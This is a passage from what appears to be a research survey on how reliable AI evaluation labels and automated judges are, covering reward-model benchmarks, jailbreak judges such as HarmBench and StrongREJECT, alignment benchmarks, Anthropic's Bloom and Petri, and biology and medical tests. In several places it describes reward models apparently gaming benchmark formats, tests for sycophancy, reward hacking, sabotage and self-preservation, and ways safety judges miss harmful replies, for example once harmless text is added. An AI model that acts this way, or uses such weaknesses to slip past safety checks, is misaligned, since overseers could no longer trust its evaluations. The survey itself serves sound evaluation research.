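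The remaining flagged items have no single best answer. One is a request for an environmental charity's slogan, with two reasonable responses. Land and Bikel argue that such pairs can be useful in training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test items because each label counts as the truth.

Of the items that reached this stage of the audit, the test flagged 10% in RewardBench 2 and 4% in the original RewardBench. These are only suspected errors, but 10% is still large compared with the gap of about one point between the first- and fifth-placed reward models.

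### Label errors in HH-RLHF

Similar problems affect HH-RLHF, a much larger set of human labels released by Anthropic. Each item is a conversation with two replies and a label for the one that a person found more helpful or less harmful. The set has 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Song, Watson and colleagues audited both parts in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (July 2026).

The team looked for labels that conflict with the labels on similar prompts. For each pair, they measured the probability a language model assigned to the human choice, then showed it a similar pair with its label and measured again. They repeated this with 15 similar pairs. A sharp drop in probability suggests that the label contradicts its neighbours. A sharp rise is also suspicious, because it usually means that the initial probability was very low. The team flagged the 450 test pairs with the most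 extreme results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and confirmed 191 errors among the flagged pairs and their neighbours. Two models from other companies repeated the comparison, but no person relabelled the pairs. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38.

It is hard to say how common such errors are across the whole test set. Gemini found fault with the labels of 31.5% of the flagged pairs, but also with those of 18.4% of pairs chosen at random. Either a large share of HH-RLHF's labels is doubtful or Gemini finds fault too often, and the low agreement between the three models makes the second explanation plausible.

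The errors affect scores. Three chatbots disagreed with about 37% of the human labels overall, but with 73% to 83% of those Gemini had confirmed as errors. On these items, a model loses points for choosing the reply that Gemini rated better. Gemini and the chatbots are all language models, so some of their agreement may reflect shared preferences.

When Song and colleagues corrected or removed the 191 errors in the test set, the accuracy of one trained model rose from 68.5% to 69.2%. Cleaning the training data improved accuracy on the original test set by about half a point, so the test set's errors could hide a real improvement of that size. The gain from cleaning the training data is uncertain, because the team trained only one model from scratch on each version of the data. In a follow-up with five shorter runs per version, models trained on corrected data consistently did better on the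 test items whose labels Gemini had reversed.

### A small human core behind 26 million pairs

The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the mistaken labels in Land and Bikel's audit. It stood out from its peers on preference benchmarks but not on factual multiple-choice questions. Its developer, Skywork AI, had built the training data by expanding a much smaller set of human-checked comparisons.

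Liu and colleagues, who developed it, began with public comparisons from more than 40 sources. Over eight rounds, people verified some of the pairs using search engines and AI assistants, and language models labelled others. Liu's team called the human-verified pairs "gold" and the rest "silver". They trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. Wherever it made a mistake, they looked for up to eight similar pairs in the unlabelled pool. Language models then labelled those pairs, using similar gold pairs as worked examples.

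The eight rounds produced about one million pairs, including the silver pairs, so people must have verified fewer than that. In a second stage, which used no human labelling, the team kept existing pairs when its reward model agreed with the label and sent most of the others to language models. This brought the total to 26 million, or more than 26 pairs for every one that a person had verified.

In tests of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on how people worked. It was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two replies, and 3.2 when they had guidelines and research tools. The second stage can still miss errors, because if the reward model makes the same mistake as an existing label, the two will agree and the pair will enter the training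 data unchecked.

In the second stage, Liu and colleagues also used a "gold reward model", which they trained only on human-verified pairs to approximate people's preferences. The phrase has a different meaning in research on overoptimisation, where training pushes too hard on an imperfect reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised replies against the second model. Past a certain point, the replies' scores from the gold model fell. Those scores were correct by definition, because they served as the truth in the simulation. They are therefore not gold labels in the ordinary sense, and agreement with them does not show that a reward model matches real people.

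### Contamination or excessive tuning

Skywork's data had overlapped with RewardBench before. In 2024, Nathan Lambert reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that some of the top reward models had been trained on a Skywork dataset that unintentionally contained RewardBench prompts. The prompts came from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty chat template so that it generates user prompts. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts, which the model then reproduced.

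*Skywork-Reward* (2024) confirmed the overlap and traced it to about 5,000 Magpie prompts. Skywork then released a cleaned dataset, which cut the number of matching prompts from 5,402 to 445. Models retrained on the cleaned data scored slightly higher, so there is no sign that the leak had inflated the earlier results. One likely reason is that a prompt alone does not reveal which reply the benchmark prefers. The cleaned dataset later became the starting point for Skywork-Reward-V2.

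Land and Bikel treat both contamination and excessive tuning as possible explanations for the 78% agreement. Contamination is possible because Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on public preference data, and the benchmarks draw on many of the same sources. A public benchmark can also lead to excessive tuning if it influences which synthetic data developers generate and which version of a model they release. Skywork has not released the V2 training data, and it's impossible to tell from the models' answers alone which explanation is right.

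Wang had already found a different sign of trouble in July 2025, using JudgeBench, another of the benchmarks. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which reply is correct. Four Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, or seven to nine questions. An experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 40 million pairs, lost 13.6 points, or 21 questions, and fell below the standard version. This suggests it had learned the format of the questions as well as how to judge the answers. Wang calls this possible but not definitive evidence of gaming.

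Wang traces the underlying problem to these benchmarks publishing all their items while many developers keep their training data secret. Developers who release their data are at a disadvantage to those who don't, because others can check the released data for leaks. Wang suggests that leaderboards show which developers have released their data, and that some benchmarks keep their items private.

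## Automated judges of harmful replies and misaligned conduct

Reward-model benchmarks compare replies to the same prompt, but a safety test needs a verdict on each reply by itself, such as whether a chatbot gave real help with a crime. Researchers usually summarise these verdicts as an attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain forbidden content that succeed. A language model often judges whether each attempt succeeded, so its errors carry over into the published rate.

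Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that lead a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. Many early studies searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted the jailbreak as a success if they found none. Two benchmarks from February 2024, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, included automated judges that their developers had checked against human judgments.

### HarmBench's 600 replies

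Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, tested 33 models with 18 ways of eliciting harmful replies. To score the results, they trained a judge based on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. It learned from GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 followed prompts that the team had tuned on a gold set:

1. The team picked about 600 replies, pairing one that their classifier had flagged with one that it had passed.
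2. People labelled the replies, and the majority verdict became the gold label.
3. The team revised GPT-4's prompts until its verdicts closely matched the gold labels.
4. GPT-4 labelled 10,000 to 15,000 new replies. The team added the cases where the Llama judge disagreed with GPT-4 to its training data, retrained it, and repeated this step 15 times.

The finished judge agreed with 93.2% of the gold labels, compared with 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 prompt and 69.9% for phrase searching. As with OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the judge's score was not measured on held-out data. Tuning could explain some of its five-point lead over the earlier prompt, but could hardly explain the 23-point lead over phrase searching.

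HarmBench's appendix has an entry for agreement between the annotators, but it is blank. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, later measured it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Three annotators labelled each reply, with a κ of 0.736 between them. If half the replies are harmful, pₑ is 0.5 and any two annotators agree on about 87% of replies. Each annotator then matches the majority label on about 93% of them. The judge therefore matches the gold labels about as well as a single annotator does.

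HarmBench also supplies a second judge for people developing attacks, so that they don't optimise directly against the official one. This protects the official score only if the two judges make different mistakes. The official judge made 41 errors on the gold set and the second made 51, with 26 in common. If their errors were independent, they would share only three or four. An attack that exploits the second judge's mistakes could therefore often succeed against the official one too, although Mazeika and colleagues consider the judges distinct enough.

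### StrongREJECT and useful answers

HarmBench counts a clear attempt to comply as a success, even if the code the chatbot writes doesn't run. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ask instead how much a reply would help someone with a harmful goal. They found that jailbreaks that are good at overcoming refusals also tend to make a model's answers worse, so a chatbot may agree to help and then produce nothing of use. Their judge is a language model that answers three questions about a reply, which a formula combines:

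score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The "refused" rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two range from 0 to 1. The team chose those two from ten candidates, which also included "articulate" and "comprehensive", because they best predicted the researchers' own scores on replies to 15 prompts.

For the gold set, five people hired through the labelling company Labelbox scored replies to 60 prompts until the $2,500 budget ran out. This produced 1,361 labelled replies, each with the median of the five scores as its gold label. Few jailbreaks worked on the three safety-trained models the team had planned to use, so they added a fourth model without safety training. Otherwise the set would have contained too few harmful replies to test whether a judge recognises them.

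The StrongREJECT judge's scores differed from the gold labels by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.090 for HarmBench's judge and 0.580 for phrase searching. Harmless replies are easy to score, which lowers these averages. On replies that people had scored above zero, the average error was 0.196 for StrongREJECT and 0.239 for HarmBench.

The 1,361 labels are also worth less than the same number of independent ones, because replies to one prompt tend to raise the same difficulties. If there are m replies per prompt and the judge's errors on them have a correlation of ρ, then n labels carry about as much information as

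n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent labels. With ρ at 0.1, the StrongREJECT set is worth about 430.

The loss can be greater in newer sets. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, describes 859 labelled replies from only 15 prompts. At the same correlation, they carry about as much information as 130 independent labels. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on two narrower questions. The other 819 then had one labeller each. The developers used the set to choose between judges and to clarify the labelling standard, so a fair estimate of the chosen judges' accuracy would need fresh labels.

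### When people check what a judge has flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four established judges, including HarmBench's, do little better than chance in tests of jailbreaks. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, both directly and with four jailbreak methods. A version of StrongREJECT's judge screened the replies, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

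People rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these shares as 78% and 22%, but the counts work out to 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also states that replies become rarer as the rating rises.

A difference in standards is unlikely to explain so many false alarms. StrongREJECT's judge checks for useful help, and the labellers counted any compliance, whether or not the content would work. A reply that gives useful help should normally count as compliance too.

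A judge can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the replies it flags. One jailbreak method tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 replies are harmful, and the judge catches all 10 and passes 99.6% of the rest. It will also flag about 40 harmless replies, so only about 20% of its flags will be correct.

A judge's false alarms can inflate attack success rates, because researchers usually count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the replies to it. With a specificity of 99.6% and independent errors, 100 harmless replies have a 33% chance of producing at least one false alarm. One study corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the share of flags that were right. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the correction.

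This correction can only lower a success rate. The labels cover only replies that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged, so they can't be used to count the harmful replies it missed. A full correction also needs labels on replies the judge did not flag, as a later section explains.

The researchers also suggest collecting several flagged replies per request. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flags give a 92% chance that at least one is right. But a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request may well make the same mistake on the next, so the real chance is probably lower.

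### How close to chance are the judges?

The researchers tested the four judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, balanced so that half were harmful for each combination of model and prompting method. Accuracy varied with the combination. On replies to direct requests, HarmBench's judge was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Accuracy also varied with the topic of the request. Average accuracy across all four judges was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

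These low figures partly reflect the choice of replies. StrongREJECT's judge had flagged all 2,746, so it would score exactly 50% on this set, however accurate it is on ordinary replies. Any judge that responds to the same features will also flag most of these replies and score close to 50%. The test measures whether a judge can separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistakes, which is much harder than telling harmful replies from refusals.

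That is still a serious weakness, because attack success rates depend on the flagged replies. Changing the threshold would not fix it. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. One judge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the prompting method.

Combining judges doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When three of the four judges got a reply wrong, the fourth usually did too, with accuracies as low as 17% on those replies.

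Judges do much better on other test sets. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT's judge agreed with 89.5% of human labels on one set and HarmBench's with 88.3%. On a second set, which leaves out refusals, StrongREJECT's judge agreed with 93.0%. Its F1 there was lower, at 85.0%, because the set is unbalanced. Removing refusals therefore doesn't by itself reduce judges to chance. Much of the gap between test sets probably comes from testing only on replies that one judge has already flagged.

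The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have had only a light check. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and hired labellers did the other 4,272 after passing a quiz of ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. If each assignment was one reply, the 95% Wilson interval for the agreement rate runs from about 88% to 98%. If the labels were wrong 12% of the time, independently of the judge's errors, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% would appear about 80% accurate, so random labelling errors alone can't account for an average accuracy of 57%.

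The researchers also propose an easier benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy on these is 70%, but the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Each request has only about 27 replies in the balanced set, so some will look easy by chance. If all 100 requests were equally hard and the four judges made identical mistakes, picking the best 41 would still raise the average by about nine points. The gain is smaller if the judges' mistakes differ, but 70% is still likely to be too high.

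### Missed harm and changes of style

To find the harm that judges miss, we need a set that includes harmful replies whether or not a judge flagged them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used 100 human-labelled replies, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the originals on at least 99% of the rewritten replies, so the new styles barely affected how people judged them.

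The judges were less consistent. HarmBench's judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, so its sensitivity fell from 88% to 64%. Google's ShieldGemma went from 25 misses to 35. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, but that change is too small to be sure of with 50 replies. WildGuard is also an open judge. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer reply but raised three more false alarms. Rewriting the replies as bulleted lists made little difference to any of the four judges.

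Deliberately manipulating the replies had larger effects. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it classified all 50 harmful ones as safe after Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to them.

The results for HarmBench's judge show how much a score depends on the choice of replies.

| Test set | Replies | Accuracy of HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | The gold set behind GPT-4's prompts | 93.2% |
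| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* | A separate human-labelled set | 88.3% |
| Eiras and colleagues, original style | Half harmful | 83% |
| Eiras and colleagues, story style | The same replies, rewritten | 75% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Gemma, direct requests | Half harmful, all with a StrongREJECT flag | 58% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B, direct requests | Half harmful, all with a StrongREJECT flag | 45% |

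WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 scored 93% and 92% on the original replies in *Know Thy Judge*, compared with 83% for HarmBench. But the two higher-scoring judges came out after the replies were public, and Eiras and colleagues point out that both may have been trained on these or similar examples, so the comparison could favour them.

### How judges age

A judge can also become less accurate because the models it grades have changed. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied this with maths and general-knowledge questions that have known answers. Each test item paired a correct reply with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. An older, weaker group of models solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems, and a newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%.

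The team trained nine judges on the weaker models' replies, using three base models and three training methods. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' maths replies.

Such a drop may occur because the judge's training data is out of date or because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues trained new judges on the stronger models' replies and tested them on the same items as the old judges. The new judges did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

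Two judges based on Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy on the stronger models' replies, apparently for different reasons. The one trained by imitating correct verdicts lost 4.1 points, and training on newer data recovered only 0.3, so harder replies were probably the main cause. The one trained by comparing correct verdicts with incorrect ones lost 5.5 points, and newer data improved its accuracy by 7.0, which suggests that outdated training was the main cause.

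Judges trained on newer replies still graded older ones about as well, with changes between −3.3 and +2.1 points. New questions often caused larger losses than new models. A judge's accuracy was up to 10.2 points lower on questions absent from its training data than on new replies to familiar questions.

None of these tasks involved harm, so the effects may differ in size for safety judges, but the risk still applies. HarmBench's judge was trained on replies from models available by early 2024, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

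An average over several models can hide this kind of problem. Guo and colleagues compared Jev, the commercial judge from the opening section, with human labels on the StrongREJECT gold set. Over all four models, Jev's κ was 0.809, almost the same as the benchmark's own judge at 0.811. On replies from GPT-3.5 alone, Jev's κ was 0.668, compared with 0.790 for the benchmark's judge.

### Labels in 44 alignment benchmarks

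Guo and colleagues tested Jev on 44 existing benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task). They also checked how well founded each benchmark's labels were, although they did not set out to survey the field. They counted labels as validated if the labels followed mechanically from a known answer or if someone had measured how well the scoring method agreed with people.

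Of the 44 benchmarks, 11 had validated labels and 25 did not. The team reclassified the other eight after auditing cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the label. In four of those eight, the label depended on information that Jev had not received, so the label could be correct even though no judge could work it out from the text. The other four had scoring faults.

One of these is a sycophancy test, whose label should record whether a model changes its answer to suit the user but instead records whether the answer is correct. When Guo and colleagues gave Jev the correct answer, its AUROC against this official label rose from 0.54 to 0.94. They also made a label for whether the model had moved towards the user's suggestion, and giving Jev the correct answer lowered its AUROC against that label from 0.71 to 0.29. A judge could therefore score well on this benchmark while being worse than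 chance at detecting sycophancy.

Another benchmark tests whether models decline questions they should not answer. When two language models graded the same replies with the official prompt, their agreement was barely better than chance (κ = 0.05).

Guo and colleagues recommend asking Jev one general question about each reply and setting the alarm threshold with ten labelled items. Jev usually ranks replies well, with a median AUROC of 0.886, but its probabilities are too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. A threshold fitted on ten labels raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793.

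However, the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, mostly from four scored by fixed rules. On validated labels, the fitted threshold lowered F1 by 0.025. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching how a particular scoring method assigns labels rather than from detecting failures better.

Ten labels may also include no failures. If 10% of replies are bad, the chance that ten random ones are all good is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A sample with no failures gives no way to tell how high the threshold can go before the judge starts to miss them.

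### Bloom and Petri

Anthropic has released two tools, Petri and Bloom, that create new test situations automatically instead of reusing a fixed set. Petri explores a model's behaviour through long conversations with simulated users and tools. Bloom generates many scenarios that could bring out one behaviour specified by a researcher, such as sabotage or self-preservation, and estimates how often and how severely it occurs. Anthropic says tests need to be generated quickly because existing ones can end up in training data or become outdated.

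Generating new scenarios does not update the gold labels used to check the judge, however. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report a strong correlation between the tool's scores and their own hand labels. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, the check compared 11 candidate judges on 40 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human labels. Joshua Berkowitz's *How Bloom Is Transforming Automated Behavioral Evaluations for Frontier AI Models* gives Opus 4.1's rank correlation as 0.86.

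With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The measured correlation is probably slightly too high, because Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 candidates on the same transcripts. The 40 transcripts cover several behaviours, so there can't be many for each. The judge could therefore be poor at recognising one behaviour without much effect on the overall correlation.

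A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that rated every transcript two points too severely would still have a perfect correlation of 1. This matters when researchers estimate how often a model misbehaves, because the estimate depends on how many scores pass a cut-off.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on models they had deliberately made to misbehave. Rubinlake reports that Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so Bloom's result may have been correct.

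This kind of test needs no labels on individual transcripts, because the researchers know which models they altered. But they prompted these models to misbehave, and a model told to misbehave may do so more openly than one that learned to in training, so Bloom could pass this test and still miss subtler misconduct.

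## Expert-written question sets in biology and medicine

Developers need specialists to write test questions in biology and medicine and to decide which answers are correct. Few people can judge whether a chatbot's advice on a failed virology experiment would work, or whether a dose is safe for a patient with kidney disease, whereas almost anyone can tell whether a chatbot has refused a request.

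The results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. OpenAI uses levels called High and Critical. In 2026 it judged that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology research, had reached High but not Critical.

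A written test is better at ruling out a danger than at establishing one. A model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed probably can't guide a novice through a harder one. But even with a capable model, the novice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 follows this reasoning, using evidence that included virology questions, expert testing and trials with people. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed a risk threshold, so it released it with stricter safeguards.

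### Questions close to dangerous knowledge

An early set of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They are called a proxy because they cover knowledge related to weapons without giving instructions for making them. Li's team also used them to test unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. But a model can often pick the right option by elimination, and recognising a correct fact is much easier than solving a problem in the laboratory.

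The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) comes closer to laboratory work. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover methods and experiments that have gone wrong but leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model called Beam, the full set has 279 questions. Beam's developers used only the 107 that don't require an image. Experts scored 21.1% on those, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models.

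Leading models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks by mid-2025, so beating the experts no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. Small differences between models are also hard to detect with 107 questions, because the 95% margin of error at a score of 50% is about 9.5 percentage points.

The experts' low score makes the answer key hard to check. If qualified virologists miss four out of five questions, one virologist's disagreement with the key is weak evidence that the key is wrong. A reviewer who reads the reasoning behind an answer can judge it better, but may still accept a plausible mistake.

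### HealthBench and disagreement among physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests for bad medical advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and GPT-4.1 marks which criteria a reply meets.

To check GPT-4.1, OpenAI asked physicians to grade replies against 34 general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and two physicians graded most cases. The data keep every physician's judgment instead of a single settled verdict for each case.

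The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking criteria as met at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. These figures imply a κ of just under 0.4, compared with 0.736 for the people who labelled HarmBench's replies.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on F1 averaged over met and unmet criteria. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44, so GPT-4.1 detects unmet criteria. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but they agreed so little that this does not show its grades are right.

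Stricter selection of physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' leniency explained 2.4% of the variation in their labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest came from the particular case or from chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer conversations could therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation.

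Parts of HealthBench are close to saturation. In OpenAI's tests of its 2025 models, most scored around 90% on a subset whose criteria at least two physicians had validated. The criteria that physicians agree on most easily may also be the easiest for models to meet. In the same tests, o3 scored 59.8% on the full set and 31.6% on a harder subset of 1,000 conversations.

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. The developers oversampled the hardest conversations, and about a third of the examples come from physicians trying to expose weaknesses in models. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The model may lead partly because its replies cover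 the rubric more thoroughly, so the scores don't show that its advice is safer.

A reply can meet a rubric's criteria and still contain a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took replies written by o3 and had another model insert one medical error into each, drawn from 13 types such as a wrong dose or a missed warning sign. They graded both versions against the same rubrics, from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, and the scores often stayed the same. In one example, a hundredfold error in a dose did not noticeably change the score.

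Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered replies, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics caught errors best when a criterion named the fact in question. But physicians can't list every mistake a future model might make, and adding criteria for known types of error also made the grader flag some of the original replies.

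### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The best evidence on how often expert answer keys are wrong comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a general knowledge test of 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Question writers also had to find questions that leading models got wrong. This requirement favours hard questions, but also questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

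In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that nearly 29 percent of the answers were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*). For one question, about which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002, the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a few atoms of it, that theory predicts it to be a solid, and that geochemists don't count it as terrestrial matter.

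Phan's team responded with expert reviews of its own and found lower rates of disagreement with the answers.

| Check | Questions | What counts as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | Disagreement across several experts | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement across several experts | About 18% |
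| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | One dissenting expert | 25% |

FutureHouse gives a margin of error of 3.7 points, so its result is close to the 25% that Phan and colleagues found when they counted a question as faulty if even one expert dissented. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object.

Reviewers can flag an answer after one expert objects or require two objections, and neither rule is clearly better. Suppose three experts review each answer, and each wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and detects 60% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, flagging after one objection catches 94% of the wrong answers but also flags 27% of the correct ones. Requiring two objections flags only 3% of the correct answers but catches only 65% of the wrong ones.

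In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published a larger revision, *HLE-Verified*. They combined expert review with repeated attempts by several AI models to answer each question. They accepted 668 items unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not establish whether another 689 were sound.

Almost three-quarters of the items were corrected, but fewer had wrong answers, because some corrections affected only the worked solution, which has no effect on a model's score. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points on items where the question or answer changed, and by about 8 to 11.5 points across all the text-only items. The ratio between these increases suggests that scoring faults affected about a quarter of the items, which is similar to FutureHouse's estimate for chemistry and biology.

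Some of the gain may come from the method, because models helped find and repair the faulty items. Experts made the final decisions after seeing the models' proposals. If they gave the models' answers too much weight, the revised key would favour models.

The order of the seven models in the main comparison stayed the same, apart from a tie that the revision broke. A faulty answer key may therefore be good enough for ranking models, but it is less suitable for a risk threshold, which depends on a model's absolute capability. If 18% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will score only 82%. In a test of dangerous knowledge, such errors make a capable model look safer than it is.

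Few people can correct these errors, because a question on a narrow topic may need one of the handful of researchers who work on it. Zhai's team labelled each unresolved item with the expertise it requires. Humanity's Last Exam invited the public to report mistakes. Public review is risky for questions close to dangerous knowledge, because publishing them could spread that knowledge and put the answers into future training data.

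### A trial in a real laboratory

Even a perfect answer key would not show whether a model can help someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that tested this directly. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Each was given up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025.

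The researchers assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had received four hours of training in using such models. Participants worked alone on five tasks, including a core set of three that modelled the production of a virus. They had goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a language model.

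| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the language-model group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the other group. This result is less reliable than the main comparison because it leaves out people who dropped out and is one of several tests. More people in the language-model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

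Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have reduced the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong's team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

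The participants' experience suggests why a model with a high test score might be of limited use. Models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and as novices they may not have known enough to notice. Novices also may not know what to ask, whereas benchmark questions are written by experts in precise technical language. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Using the models more did not predict success at cell culture.

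The trial provides little evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before it ended. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and users may have become better at getting help from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also did not test whether people could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project, or how much a trained scientist would gain.

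A developer can rerun a question set on each new model, but a trial like this takes months. Hong's team published the results about six months after the last session, when newer models were already available. The trial is closer than a question set to the danger the developer wants to measure, but its results are less current.

### How Anthropic combines the evidence

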